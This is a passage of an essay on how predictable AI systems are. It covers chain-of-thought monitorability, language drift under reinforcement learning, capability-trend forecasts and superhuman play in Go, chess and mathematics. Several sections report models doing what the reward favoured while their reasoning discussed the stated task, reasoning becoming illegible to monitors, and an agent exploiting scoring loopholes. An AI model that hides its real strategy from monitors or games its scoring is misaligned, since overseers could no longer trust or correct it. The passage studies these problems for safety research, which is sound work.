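Reasoning can even point an observer to the wrong method. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained three models on three tasks where the reward favoured something other than the stated goal. Over training, the models increasingly did what was rewarded, while continuing to discuss the task as stated in their reasoning. Anyone who forecast the method from that reasoning would have been confidently wrong, and would have done better to look at the rewards.

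### Reasoning that people cannot follow

RLVR can change the language of a model's reasoning as well as its content. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives a mild example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land," which means that only owners can merge. A more extreme example is the line "Ear illusions," which appeared in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 during an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models.

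Sullivan and Koller also cite evidence that models make some use of text that people find illegible. It comes from tests of 14 models on graduate-level science questions. Six Claude models stayed legible, but all four of the other reasoning models sometimes became illegible and then returned to normal language for the answer. The illegible text was more common on harder questions and appeared mostly late in the reasoning. When one of the four, QwQ, had to answer using only what it had written before the text became illegible, its wrong answers rose by 36 per cent.

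Part of that rise may have come from stopping early, since the cut also removed any clear reasoning that came later. In a separate test with 100 attempts at each question, legibility had almost no correlation with correctness (0.06 on average), so the strange language doesn't seem to be a better way of thinking. Because the opening was usually clear, a reader could still have learned the strategy if it appeared there.

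Sullivan and Koller define language drift with the same divergence that measures a base model's distance from human writers. For a prompt $x$, let $P(z,y \mid x)$ be the probability that a person would write the reasoning $z$ and the answer $y$, and $\pi(z,y \mid x)$ the probability that the model would. Drift is the divergence between the two, averaged over prompts:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = E_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z,y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y \mid x)\big)\big]$$

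Drift is large when the model almost never writes things that people do write. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because nobody knows $P$, but its definition is precise enough for Sullivan and Koller to prove three theorems about it.

1. RLVR puts no upper limit on drift.
2. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked examples, does put a finite limit on it.
3. For any limit on drift, there is a looser limit that allows a higher reward.

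The proof of the first theorem uses a hypothetical model that always writes the reasoning a person would be least likely to write, followed by the right answer. Blending more and more of this model into the starting model never lowers the reward, which depends only on the answer, but the drift grows without limit. The second theorem assumes that the worked examples are a fixed distance from human language and that training never lets the model fit them worse than it did at the start. This limits how far the model can move from human language, though the limit could be very high.

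The first theorem is about what the reward allows. No real training method is likely to find the strange model in the proof, and Sullivan and Koller agree that RLVR doesn't cause drift by itself. They mention other work suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

### What the third theorem proves

Sullivan and Koller take the third theorem to mean that developers can't limit drift without giving up performance. If that meant that better models must write less readable reasoning, it would be a serious problem for the human-methods view. But their definition of drift includes the answers as well as the reasoning. The two parts can be separated:

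$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z,y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y \mid x)\big) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z \mid x)\big)}_{\text{reasoning}} + \underbrace{E_{z \sim P}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y \mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid x,z)\big)\big]}_{\text{answers}}$$

The proof uses an ideal model that never gives a wrong answer. People sometimes write wrong answers, and the model gives these zero probability, so its drift is infinite regardless of the reasoning.

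Suppose everyone who attempts a certain problem does the same working, but 30 per cent make a mistake on the last line. A model reproduces their working in the same words and with the same frequencies, but makes a mistake on the last line less often.

| Model's error rate | Drift in the reasoning | Drift in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 1.46 |
| 0.01% | 0 | 2.15 |

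Each tenfold cut in errors adds about 0.69 to the total drift, so the drift has no upper limit even though the wording of the reasoning hasn't changed.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but they think it still counts as language drift. They point out that human-like reasoning about a problem people usually get wrong is mostly wrong. A model that wrote such reasoning and then gave right answers would no longer mean what people mean by the same words.

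That objection holds for a model that keeps the wrong reasoning, but a model can also switch to the right reasoning and write it in plain language. Suppose 1 per cent of human attempts at a problem contain a correct derivation. A model that writes such derivations 99 per cent of the time, in the same words those people used, has a drift of about 4.5 in its reasoning alone. The drift is high because the model rarely makes the usual mistakes, even though every line it writes could have come from a textbook.

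The theorem therefore doesn't prove that reasoning has to become unreadable for rewards to rise. Sullivan and Koller haven't yet tested it experimentally, though they cite some practical evidence of a trade-off. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model, switched between English and Chinese as it reasoned, and a penalty for mixing languages made its reasoning more readable but hurt its performance. Sullivan and Koller also say, however, that mixing languages may not be true drift, since bilingual people do it too.

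### Thirty training runs

Their experiments test a narrower idea, that drift is a side effect of learning new behaviour. They expect little drift when RLVR can succeed by sharpening what the base model can already do, but when the base model can't already do the task, nothing in the reward keeps the new reasoning close to ordinary language.

They trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, using either RLVR or supervised fine-tuning. They ran each method five times on each model, for 30 runs in total. To measure legibility, they cut each chain of thought at ten points, from the start to 90 per cent of the way through. Three other small models then guessed the final answer from the visible part, without seeing the question. A guess counted as correct if it matched the trained model's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

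| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility difference, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility difference, versions of similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Difference when other runs do the reading | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |

The differences summarise the gap over all the cut-off points, and a negative number means that the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow. Llama and Gemma could hardly solve the problems before training. Qwen often could, but then carried on inventing further questions, so its last answer was often to the wrong question. Sullivan and Koller estimate that about two-thirds of its improvement under RLVR came from learning to stop. As they had predicted, the reasoning became harder to follow in the two models that had to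 learn something new and stayed legible in the one that didn't.

This is only a small test of the idea. Only one of the three models was a case of sharpening, and it could have differed from the others for an unrelated reason. The models that read the reasoning had at most about a billion parameters, and had probably seen many worked solutions like the fine-tuning examples, which would give fine-tuned models an advantage. A person would have little trouble following most of the published RLVR examples. One uses "the cost of the dog" to mean the price of grooming it, but the arithmetic is clear.

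The last row of the table shows how well models could read reasoning from other runs of the same recipe. For Llama and Gemma, RLVR runs were worse at reading each other than fine-tuned runs were, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction. Someone who has learned to read one model's odd phrasing may have to start again with the next. If the same thing happens in large models, reasoning will be hardest to read on the tasks where RLVR adds new methods, which is where observers most need to be able to read it.

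### Training reasoning to be informative

The drift theorems assume that the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, but developers can choose a different reward. Yu and colleagues added their measures of causal importance and sufficiency to the usual reward for right answers. Both measures improved, and accuracy matched that of ordinary RLVR. Starting with a little fine-tuning on good examples of reasoning also helped.

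Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding reasoning directly might teach a model to write what the reward favours instead of what it is doing. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes a fairly direct method. A second model checks whether the reasoning openly names an influence that the researchers added to the prompt, and the reward encourages disclosure. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* instead uses a language model to infer a description of what the reward really favoured, and trains on that description. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, and the models began to discuss the real reward in their reasoning.

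Anwar and colleagues avoid using a judge during training. They sample $n$ responses to the same prompt, each with its own reasoning and output. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the model gives output $i$ after the reasoning from response $k$, and $\ell_i$ the length of output $i$. The reward for response $i$ is then

$$r_i = \frac{1}{\ell_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + \dots + p_{in})/n}$$

The reward is high when an output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from the other responses, which means the reasoning helps predict the output. A model could cheat by inventing a private code that links its reasoning to its output. To discourage this, the training also penalises changes to the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning.

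They first tried the method on a version of GPT-OSS-120B that they had trained to reason more briefly. A judge scored its reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and clarity. Shortening had lowered the average score on the science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56 per cent of that loss while keeping 80 per cent of the reduction in length. It also maintained or improved accuracy on two other benchmarks. This is evidence against a strict trade-off between performance and readable reasoning, at least when shortening caused the loss in readability.

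In another experiment, closer to forecasting, they showed two language models the first part of a chain of thought written in response to a harmful request, and asked whether the response would be safe. Across three benchmarks, the two models scored between 60 and 68 per cent on reasoning written before the training and between 66 and 75 per cent on reasoning written after it, where guessing would score 50. So training can make early reasoning more informative, but the two models were still wrong at least a quarter of the time, and predicting whether a response will be safe is much simpler than predicting a strategy.

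### What developers say about current models

In its safety report for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026). OpenAI disputes a press report that a new technique may have made the reasoning less transparent. It says Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and that this was not intentional, according to Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat, pe măsură ce capătă abilități*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring to become harder over time.

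A later OpenAI study, which Inc. Russia summarises, traced the change from GPT-5 to Astra and found that newer models can increasingly solve hard problems without detailed written steps. The researchers attributed the loss of transparency partly to the models' greater ability and partly to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power.

The architecture matters most for the serial-reasoning argument. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently made a change that lets its models compute for longer before they write each token. Webtekno's *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı* describes one such approach, recurrent depth, in which a model does several rounds of processing without writing down each one. If the 60-layer model above went through its layers ten times for every token, it could do 600 steps in a row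 instead of 60. The 6,000-step calculation would then have to pass through the text 9 times instead of 99.

The argument would still hold, but it would guarantee much less. A model that can do 600 steps between tokens has more room to choose a strategy, and perhaps to carry out much of it, before a reader sees anything. It might also plan further ahead than the models Xu and colleagues probed, in which case probes of its hidden states would become more useful as its text became less useful.

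Developers could keep more of the reasoning in the text by using a fairly small model with a long chain of thought. OpenAI's earlier research, also described by Inc. Russia, found that such a model can sometimes match a more powerful one that writes much less. The small model is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power and takes longer to answer.

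## Whether steady gains make success foreseeable

An observer who can't learn a model's strategy in advance may still be able to forecast whether the model will succeed. The observer in Vinge's and Yudkowsky's cases has to be able to do this. Christiano's view that AI improves in small steps suggests it should be fairly easy, since each new model would do a little better than the last. The evidence supports his view for average performance across many tasks, but much less for performance on any particular task.

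### What the trends forecast

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Epoch fitted a straight line to the data available on 1 September 2026. For a new leading model released on 3 September, the line gave a score of 165.3, with a 90 per cent interval from 162.0 to 170.8. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that day, and Epoch later scored it at 167.

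That was a good forecast, though the interval is almost nine points wide, or more than seven months of progress at the current pace. The index rises steadily over a year but not from month to month. The best score had not moved since June, because no model released in July or August beat Claude Fable 5's 162.5.

The gains have also sped up. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.6 in April 2024. A forecast from that score at the old rate would have been about 138 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150.

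A second measure is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50 per cent horizon as how long people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time, and reports that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses more tasks, estimates a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year at the slower rate and about 6.9-fold at the faster one. A forecaster who expects steady exponential growth must therefore choose which period's trend to extend.

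Neither measure contains any information about methods. METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, so an agent that patches a program and one that rewrites it from scratch get the same horizon if they pass equally often. A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost identical ECI scores, 150.0 and 149.97, but METR originally gave them horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes. (The interval for Opus was wide enough to include GPT-5's figure.)

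### A success curve for one model

METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, can be turned into a forecast for tasks of any length. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, METR first estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks of 289 minutes and 80 per cent of the time on tasks of 27 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the curve, which is logistic in the logarithm of task length. For a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, it is equivalent to

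$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For the curve to pass through 80 per cent at 27 minutes, $(27/289)^{\beta}$ must equal 1/4, so

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)} \approx 0.585$$

| Time a person would take | Forecast success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 94.8% |
| 27 minutes | 80.0% |
| 1 hour | 71.5% |
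| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50.0% |
| 8 hours | 42.6% |

The curve is very shallow. The forecast chance of success falls only from about 72 per cent for a one-hour task to 43 per cent for an eight-hour task. Over most of this range, an observer's forecasts would be close to a coin flip, far less confident than Yudkowsky was that Kasparov would win. The curve reaches 99 per cent only for tasks of about seven seconds. METR does not report 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and the results would be much more sensitive to broken tasks and choices of method.

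Some of the shallowness comes from METR's methods. Until March 2026, its software included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat, and removing it cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. Models also sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial, and the formula can fit those failures only by flattening the whole curve. METR demonstrated this with Opus 4.6, the next model in the series, by changing every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success and fitting the curve again. Although this change could only improve the model's results, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

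The observer also has to know how long a task would take a person. METR estimates that about 80 per cent of individual timings are within a factor of three of the true length. If a task estimated at one hour might take anywhere from 20 minutes to 3 hours, the forecast chance of success for Opus 4.5 could range from 83 per cent down to 57 per cent.

Opus 4.5 is no longer a leading model. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50 per cent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes after the fix, and METR's figures imply an 80 per cent horizon of about 70 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. None of those tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, which is now too short to show where the best models begin to fail. Developers have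 since released stronger models, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra among that month's releases.

### Jumps on single benchmarks

An average can rise steadily while its components jump, as long as they jump at different times. ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules a player has to work out, is an extreme recent example of such a jump. People can solve all the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, scored the best model at 0.5 per cent in March 2026 and Claude Opus 5 at 30 per cent in July. Latent Space reports that Astra scored 63 per cent in September.

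| Best score so far | March 2026 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 158.6 | 162.5 | 167 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.5% | 30% | 63% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and manages what the model can see and remember. Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness, which used memory features that OpenAI had designed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes that figure. The 63 and 99.9 per cent scores are for the same model on the same day, so the difference between them is not progress over time. A forecast of success therefore has to specify the harness as well as the model.

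Single tasks can jump further than whole benchmarks. METR published the results of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, released less than three months apart, on the publicly available tasks that Opus 4.5 had not already mastered:

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small chatbot with reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Get GPT-3.5 to solve competition programming problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
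| Run a small study of scaling laws | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model's damaged embedding | 50% | 100% |
| Find a formula that fits data, level 2 | 0% | 83% |
| Judge which option does worse | 0% | 0% |

The ECI rose from 150 to 155 between the two models. No one could have predicted from that rise that the chatbot task would go from impossible to routine while the last task stayed impossible. A few tasks of this kind also raised the average considerably. Opus 4.6's horizon drops from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR counts only private tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public ones. METR thinks the model is probably just unusually good at optimisation, which most of the public tasks in the table involve.

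Even the size of an overall gain can depend on which tests go into the average. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, ranks Astra joint first on its Intelligence Index with 53 points, six more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes an earlier version of the index, in which Astra is fourth and only 0.3 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How forecasters have done

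People who forecast AI progress have often underestimated it. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) about several AI milestones. According to the institute's 2025 review, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. A single unlikely event doesn't prove that a forecaster was badly calibrated, but both groups also underestimated progress on other benchmarks in the tournament.

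Extrapolating from past data doesn't always produce accurate forecasts. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* revisits a forecast of how long a task models could do without writing a chain of thought. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, the forecasters expected this horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now think that Astra, released five months after their data ended, is probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra gets nearly everything right on their tests, but even the bottom of that range is about twice what they expected by 2028.

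Astra's scores were much higher on tasks that need many steps in sequence. That would fit reports that OpenAI now lets its models compute for longer before each token. If so, the forecast failed because developers changed how the model works, which no trend in earlier results could have revealed. But Epoch's forecast of Astra's overall score was off by less than two points. Broad averages seem easier to extrapolate than specific abilities, probably because a surprise in one ability barely changes an average of many.

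### Forecasting a single task

A user usually wants to know whether a model will succeed on the task at hand, and human intuitions about difficulty are an unreliable guide. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared successive models from three families on problems such as additions and anagrams. The models did better on problems that people found easier, but they still failed some of the easiest, so a user could not assume success at any level of difficulty. The newer models also tended to give a wrong answer where older ones had avoided answering, which made their failures harder to spot.

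These models are now several generations old, and later work has found better predictors. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rated questions on 18 kinds of demand, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge they require, and used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer correctly. The predictions were right about 88 per cent of the time for models such as GPT-4o. That accuracy should be compared with the model's success rate, because if a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, always predicting success will be right 80 per cent of the time.

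METR's data suggest how much an informed observer could improve on predictions from the success curve. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, so it succeeded about half the time on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. But it succeeded in every attempt on about a third of these tasks, failed in every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An observer who knew only a task's length could do little better than guess the outcome. One who also knew which group the task belonged to would be right about five times in six, assuming that about half the attempts at the mixed tasks succeeded.

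The real figure is probably a little lower, because METR makes only a handful of attempts at each task. An agent that solves a task 90 per cent of the time has a better than even chance of succeeding in six attempts out of six.

In practice, it is hard to know in advance which group a new task belongs to. Its subject may be a better guide than its length. By one commenter's count, Opus 4.5 succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks lasting 2 to 4 hours, most of which were about cybersecurity, and on about half of those lasting 4 to 16 hours. The curve above gives a success rate of 53 to 63 per cent for the shorter tasks. The samples were small, but an observer who knew that Opus 4.5 was weak at METR's cybersecurity tasks would have forecast the results better than one who relied on the curve.

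METR also tested how well its curves predict results on new kinds of tasks by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting the curves to the rest and forecasting the missing results. The forecasts were most accurate when every model's curve had the same slope. The differences in slope between models are therefore at least partly noise, and the slope of 0.585 for Opus 4.5 may understate how reliably it succeeded on short tasks.

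Predicting whether an agent will succeed can also depend on predicting how it will attempt the task. METR's reviewers look for attempts in which an agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and rescore them where necessary, so a forecaster has to consider how likely the agent is to cheat. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* mentions that one new OpenAI model exploited loopholes so often that METR couldn't measure it.

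### Where success is reliable enough

Short, self-contained programming tasks with automatic checks are the clearest case where an observer can now confidently predict success. In METR's published figures for Opus 4.6, the fitted success rate is 90 per cent for tasks that take a person about 18 minutes. A few odd failures appear to have lowered this estimate, which suggests that the true limit is longer. It is presumably longer still for newer models.

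Mathematics problems with checkable answers are another case. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems, so an observer could confidently expect it to solve another problem from that set. But success this reliable leaves the third test almost nothing to measure, and it doesn't necessarily carry over to open research problems, which nobody selected for having a known answer.

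In cybersecurity, a model's reliability can fall sharply when the tasks change. According to noze, Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, but only 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. On ExploitGym, a harder test, it scored 42 per cent. Anyone who used the first score to forecast how well Astra would exploit newly found flaws would have been far too confident.

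In most other work, success is still too uneven or too hard to measure to predict. Astra did worse than its predecessor on several tests, including one on banking and one on scientific programming, despite its huge gain on ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that in July models still struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic tests do. An engineer can therefore be fairly sure that an agent's code will pass its tests, but much less sure that a colleague would accept it.

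## Methods in chess, Go and mathematics beyond human skill

The best chess and Go programs have been stronger than every human player for years, so an observer can be nearly certain that they will beat a human. If the observer still can't foresee how, the programs are unpredictable in the sense Vinge and Yudkowsky described. Language models reached a comparable level in mathematics only in 2026, when they began to solve famous problems that no person had solved. Experts have studied some of those solutions closely enough to say where the ideas came from and whether anyone expected them.

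### Move 37

AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, learned first from human games and then by playing itself. In March 2016 it played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game was a stone on the fifth line, farther from the edge than professionals would normally play at that stage, and some commentators took it for a mistake. The stone proved useful later, and AlphaGo won the game. DeepMind said that the part of AlphaGo trained to predict human moves had put the chance of a person playing this one at about 1 in 10,000. Someone forecasting AlphaGo's own moves should have given it a higher probability, though probably still a low one.

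Professionals thought AlphaGo's first two games against Lee Sedol were fairly even until late in each game. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) suspected that Lee's chances had been shrinking all along, and that people missed this because they were counting territory. AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning, regardless of the margin, so it did not need to build the visible lead that people expect from a strong player.

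On his reading, someone who thinks X is the best move and sees AlphaGo play Y should doubt their own judgement rather than AlphaGo's. This applies the third test to Go. He also thought the best way to forecast a very strong program's next move was to ask which move would actually lead to a win. People used to explain weak chess programs' moves by habits, such as moving the queen too much, but those explanations stopped working as the programs improved.

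Then AlphaGo lost the fourth game after some strange play. Yudkowsky added a note that the loss at least partly invalidated his account. AlphaGo now seemed to him like a superhuman player with bugs, which made a few stupid moves among many that only looked stupid. A spectator in 2016 therefore couldn't safely treat every odd move as a sign of strength. Yudkowsky said chess programs had passed this buggy stage years earlier. But a modern chess program is so likely to beat a person that a strange move can hardly raise a spectator's estimate of its chance of winning.

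### How often people and programs choose the same move

AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned Go entirely by playing itself. A blogger, Gavin, quotes a figure caption from DeepMind's paper on how often the program's preferred move matched the professional's, which was about half the time at best.

Researchers have made similar measurements in chess, using amateur games. Leela and Stockfish are standard engines, and Maia is the predecessor of Maia-2, which imitates human players. The Leela figures come from *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) and the others from *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022).

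| Program | Players | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | Rated 1100 | Over 50% |
| Stockfish | Rated 1100 | About 35% |
| Leela, one strong version | Rated 1100, 1500 or 1900 | 40% at each level |
| Leela, best result for any version | Various | 46% |

Leela matched weak and strong amateurs about equally often, so its play doesn't resemble any particular human level. Maia matched human moves more often because it learned from the games of players at one level. Its lead over the engines shrank to about 5 points for stronger players, whose moves are more often the best ones.

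A professional who disagrees with a much stronger program hasn't necessarily chosen an inferior move, because a position can have several equally good moves. This is a flaw in Gavin's argument that if AlphaGo Zero plays far better than any professional and disagrees with them half the time, professionals must be making inferior moves at least half the time. Suppose every position has two equally good moves, and the program always plays a particular one while professionals choose between them at random. They will disagree half the time without anyone making a mistake. The program can still be predictable despite this disagreement, since an observer who has learned which of the two it plays will predict every move.

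*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) defines move-matching accuracy as how often a system correctly predicts the move a human would have made. The figures are therefore also unsuitable as a test of Vingean unpredictability, which would require people to predict the machine's moves.

However, the figures do show how accurate one simple method of human forecasting would be. A professional who predicts that AlphaGo Zero will play the move he would choose himself is right about half the time, because their choices coincide about that often. Yudkowsky used this method when he imagined guessing Kasparov's moves. Someone who had studied the program's games could presumably do better, but accuracy might be lower in those games, which probably contain stranger positions than the human games used here. A forecaster who is right about half of single moves may also have little idea of the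 longer sequence. If the hits are independent, the chance of getting ten in a row is about one in a thousand.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Yudkowsky made a stronger claim about Go, that professionals sometimes couldn't see why AlphaGo's moves were good even after the game. He compared them to people in the 11th century, who would reject a diagram of an air conditioner as nonsense because they didn't know how pressure and heat are related.

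*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to extract chess concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the game entirely by self-play. The researchers' analysis suggested that some of these concepts went beyond existing human knowledge. They then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

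The result suggests that players can learn from methods they failed to foresee. Four people are too few to show how large the effect is, however, and some of AlphaZero's concepts may be impossible to extract or teach. A grandmaster who has learned one of these concepts should also be more likely to foresee the next move based on it, so a program's unpredictability depends partly on how long people have studied it.

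### The unit distance problem

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled a question the mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946. Given $n$ points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart?

Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid. In a grid of whole-number points, each point has 8 neighbours at distance $\sqrt{5}$, reached by moving one step along one axis and two along the other. It has 16 at distance $\sqrt{65}$ and 32 at distance $\sqrt{1105}$. The numbers under the square roots are 5, 5 × 13 and 5 × 13 × 17, and each new prime that is one more than a multiple of 4 doubles the count. Shrinking the grid makes the chosen distance equal to one. But larger distances need larger grids, so for $n$ points the number of pairs at distance one grows only slightly faster than $n$, at about $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ for some constant $c$. Erdős conjectured that,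 for large $n$, no arrangement could have as many as $n^{1.01}$ such pairs, and that the same holds for any other fixed exponent above 1.

The model found one that does. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, nine mathematicians in all, published a shorter version of the proof that they had checked themselves, with their individual reflections. The idea is to treat the grid points as numbers and replace them with numbers from richer systems, called number fields. Each field has a degree, which measures how much larger it is than the ordinary fractions. If $f$ is half the degree, the construction produces at most $A^f$ points and at least $\tfrac12 C^f$ pairs at distance one, where $A$ and $C$ are constants and $C$ is larger. It follows that

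$$\text{pairs} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,n^{\log C/\log A}$$

The exponent is above 1 by a fixed amount, which is what Erdős thought impossible.

In the mathematicians' short version, the amount is about $6 \times 10^{-38}$. Will Sawin, one of the nine, soon raised it to 0.014, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). With that value, doubling the number of points gives about 1 per cent more than twice as many pairs.

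Nearly everyone had expected the opposite answer. Erdős consistently believed his conjecture, and most of the effort went into trying to prove it. Few people expected AI to succeed so soon. Thomas Bloom had put the problem on a list of ten leading Erdős problems only a month earlier, and he thought AI would eventually make progress on a couple of them, but not that quickly. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at OpenAI, didn't believe the result at first, according to NDTV's *AI Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem That Stumped Experts For Decades*.

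This case therefore fails the second test for a Vingean position, because the outcome, as well as the method, surprised the experts.

### Why mathematicians missed it

The method was more familiar than the result. Alon and colleagues trace its main ideas to earlier work by number theorists, including a 1964 theorem by Golod and Shafarevich that provides the infinite sequence of number fields the construction needs. Arul Shankar called the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious. Jacob Tsimerman had himself looked for a counterexample using number fields. He had considered letting their degree grow, but found this a "very scary dynamic" that often fails.

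Sawin explains why the obvious way to generalise the grid seemed hopeless. Fixing one number field and taking larger and larger pieces of it gives Erdős's old bound whichever field one chooses, so there is no hint that changing the field would help. The model's proof instead keeps the size of the piece fixed and changes the field.

According to Bloom, finding the proof would have required a good mathematician to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, think other number fields worth exploring, and know enough theory to recognise that the right fields exist. Each condition is plausible by itself, but they rarely occur together. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if a group with the right expertise had been asked a month earlier to find a counterexample, it would have found one in about the time these mathematicians spent studying the model's counterexample.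 But nobody had a reason to assemble such a group.

Timothy Gowers offers a way to measure how far a proof is from what experts could find. He imagines giving an expert hints, encoded in $k$ bits, and letting the expert work out the rest in time $t$. The difficulty of the proof is then roughly

$$2^k + t$$

The first term is included because an expert without the hints could try every possible sequence of them, which for ten bits would mean 1,024 sequences. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and later ones would be to generalise Erdős's grid and try fields of increasing degree. Gowers guesses that the whole list would be fairly short, though he admits he is speculating wildly.

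He adds that a surprising hint should count for more. "Look for a counterexample" takes one bit to write down, but if an expert thought there was a 5 per cent chance that a counterexample existed, learning that there is one provides $\log_2(1/0.05)$, or about 4.3 bits, of information. The same calculation could measure how badly an observer forecast a model's strategy. An observer who gave the right strategy a probability of one in a thousand was missing about ten bits of information.

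Someone who knew this kind of model well might have needed fewer hints. Shankar noticed that the model spent most of its chain of thought trying to build a counterexample. Bloom says that AI often gets its most surprising results by persisting with approaches that a person would dismiss as a waste of time. An observer who knew both habits could have predicted the general approach, though hardly the details. By Yudkowsky's standard for chess programs, a system whose habits still help to predict its moves is some way below the highest level of skill.

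Hindsight makes the method look more predictable than it was. None of the nine recorded a forecast before seeing the proof, and Tsimerman warns that it's always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

### Following the proof

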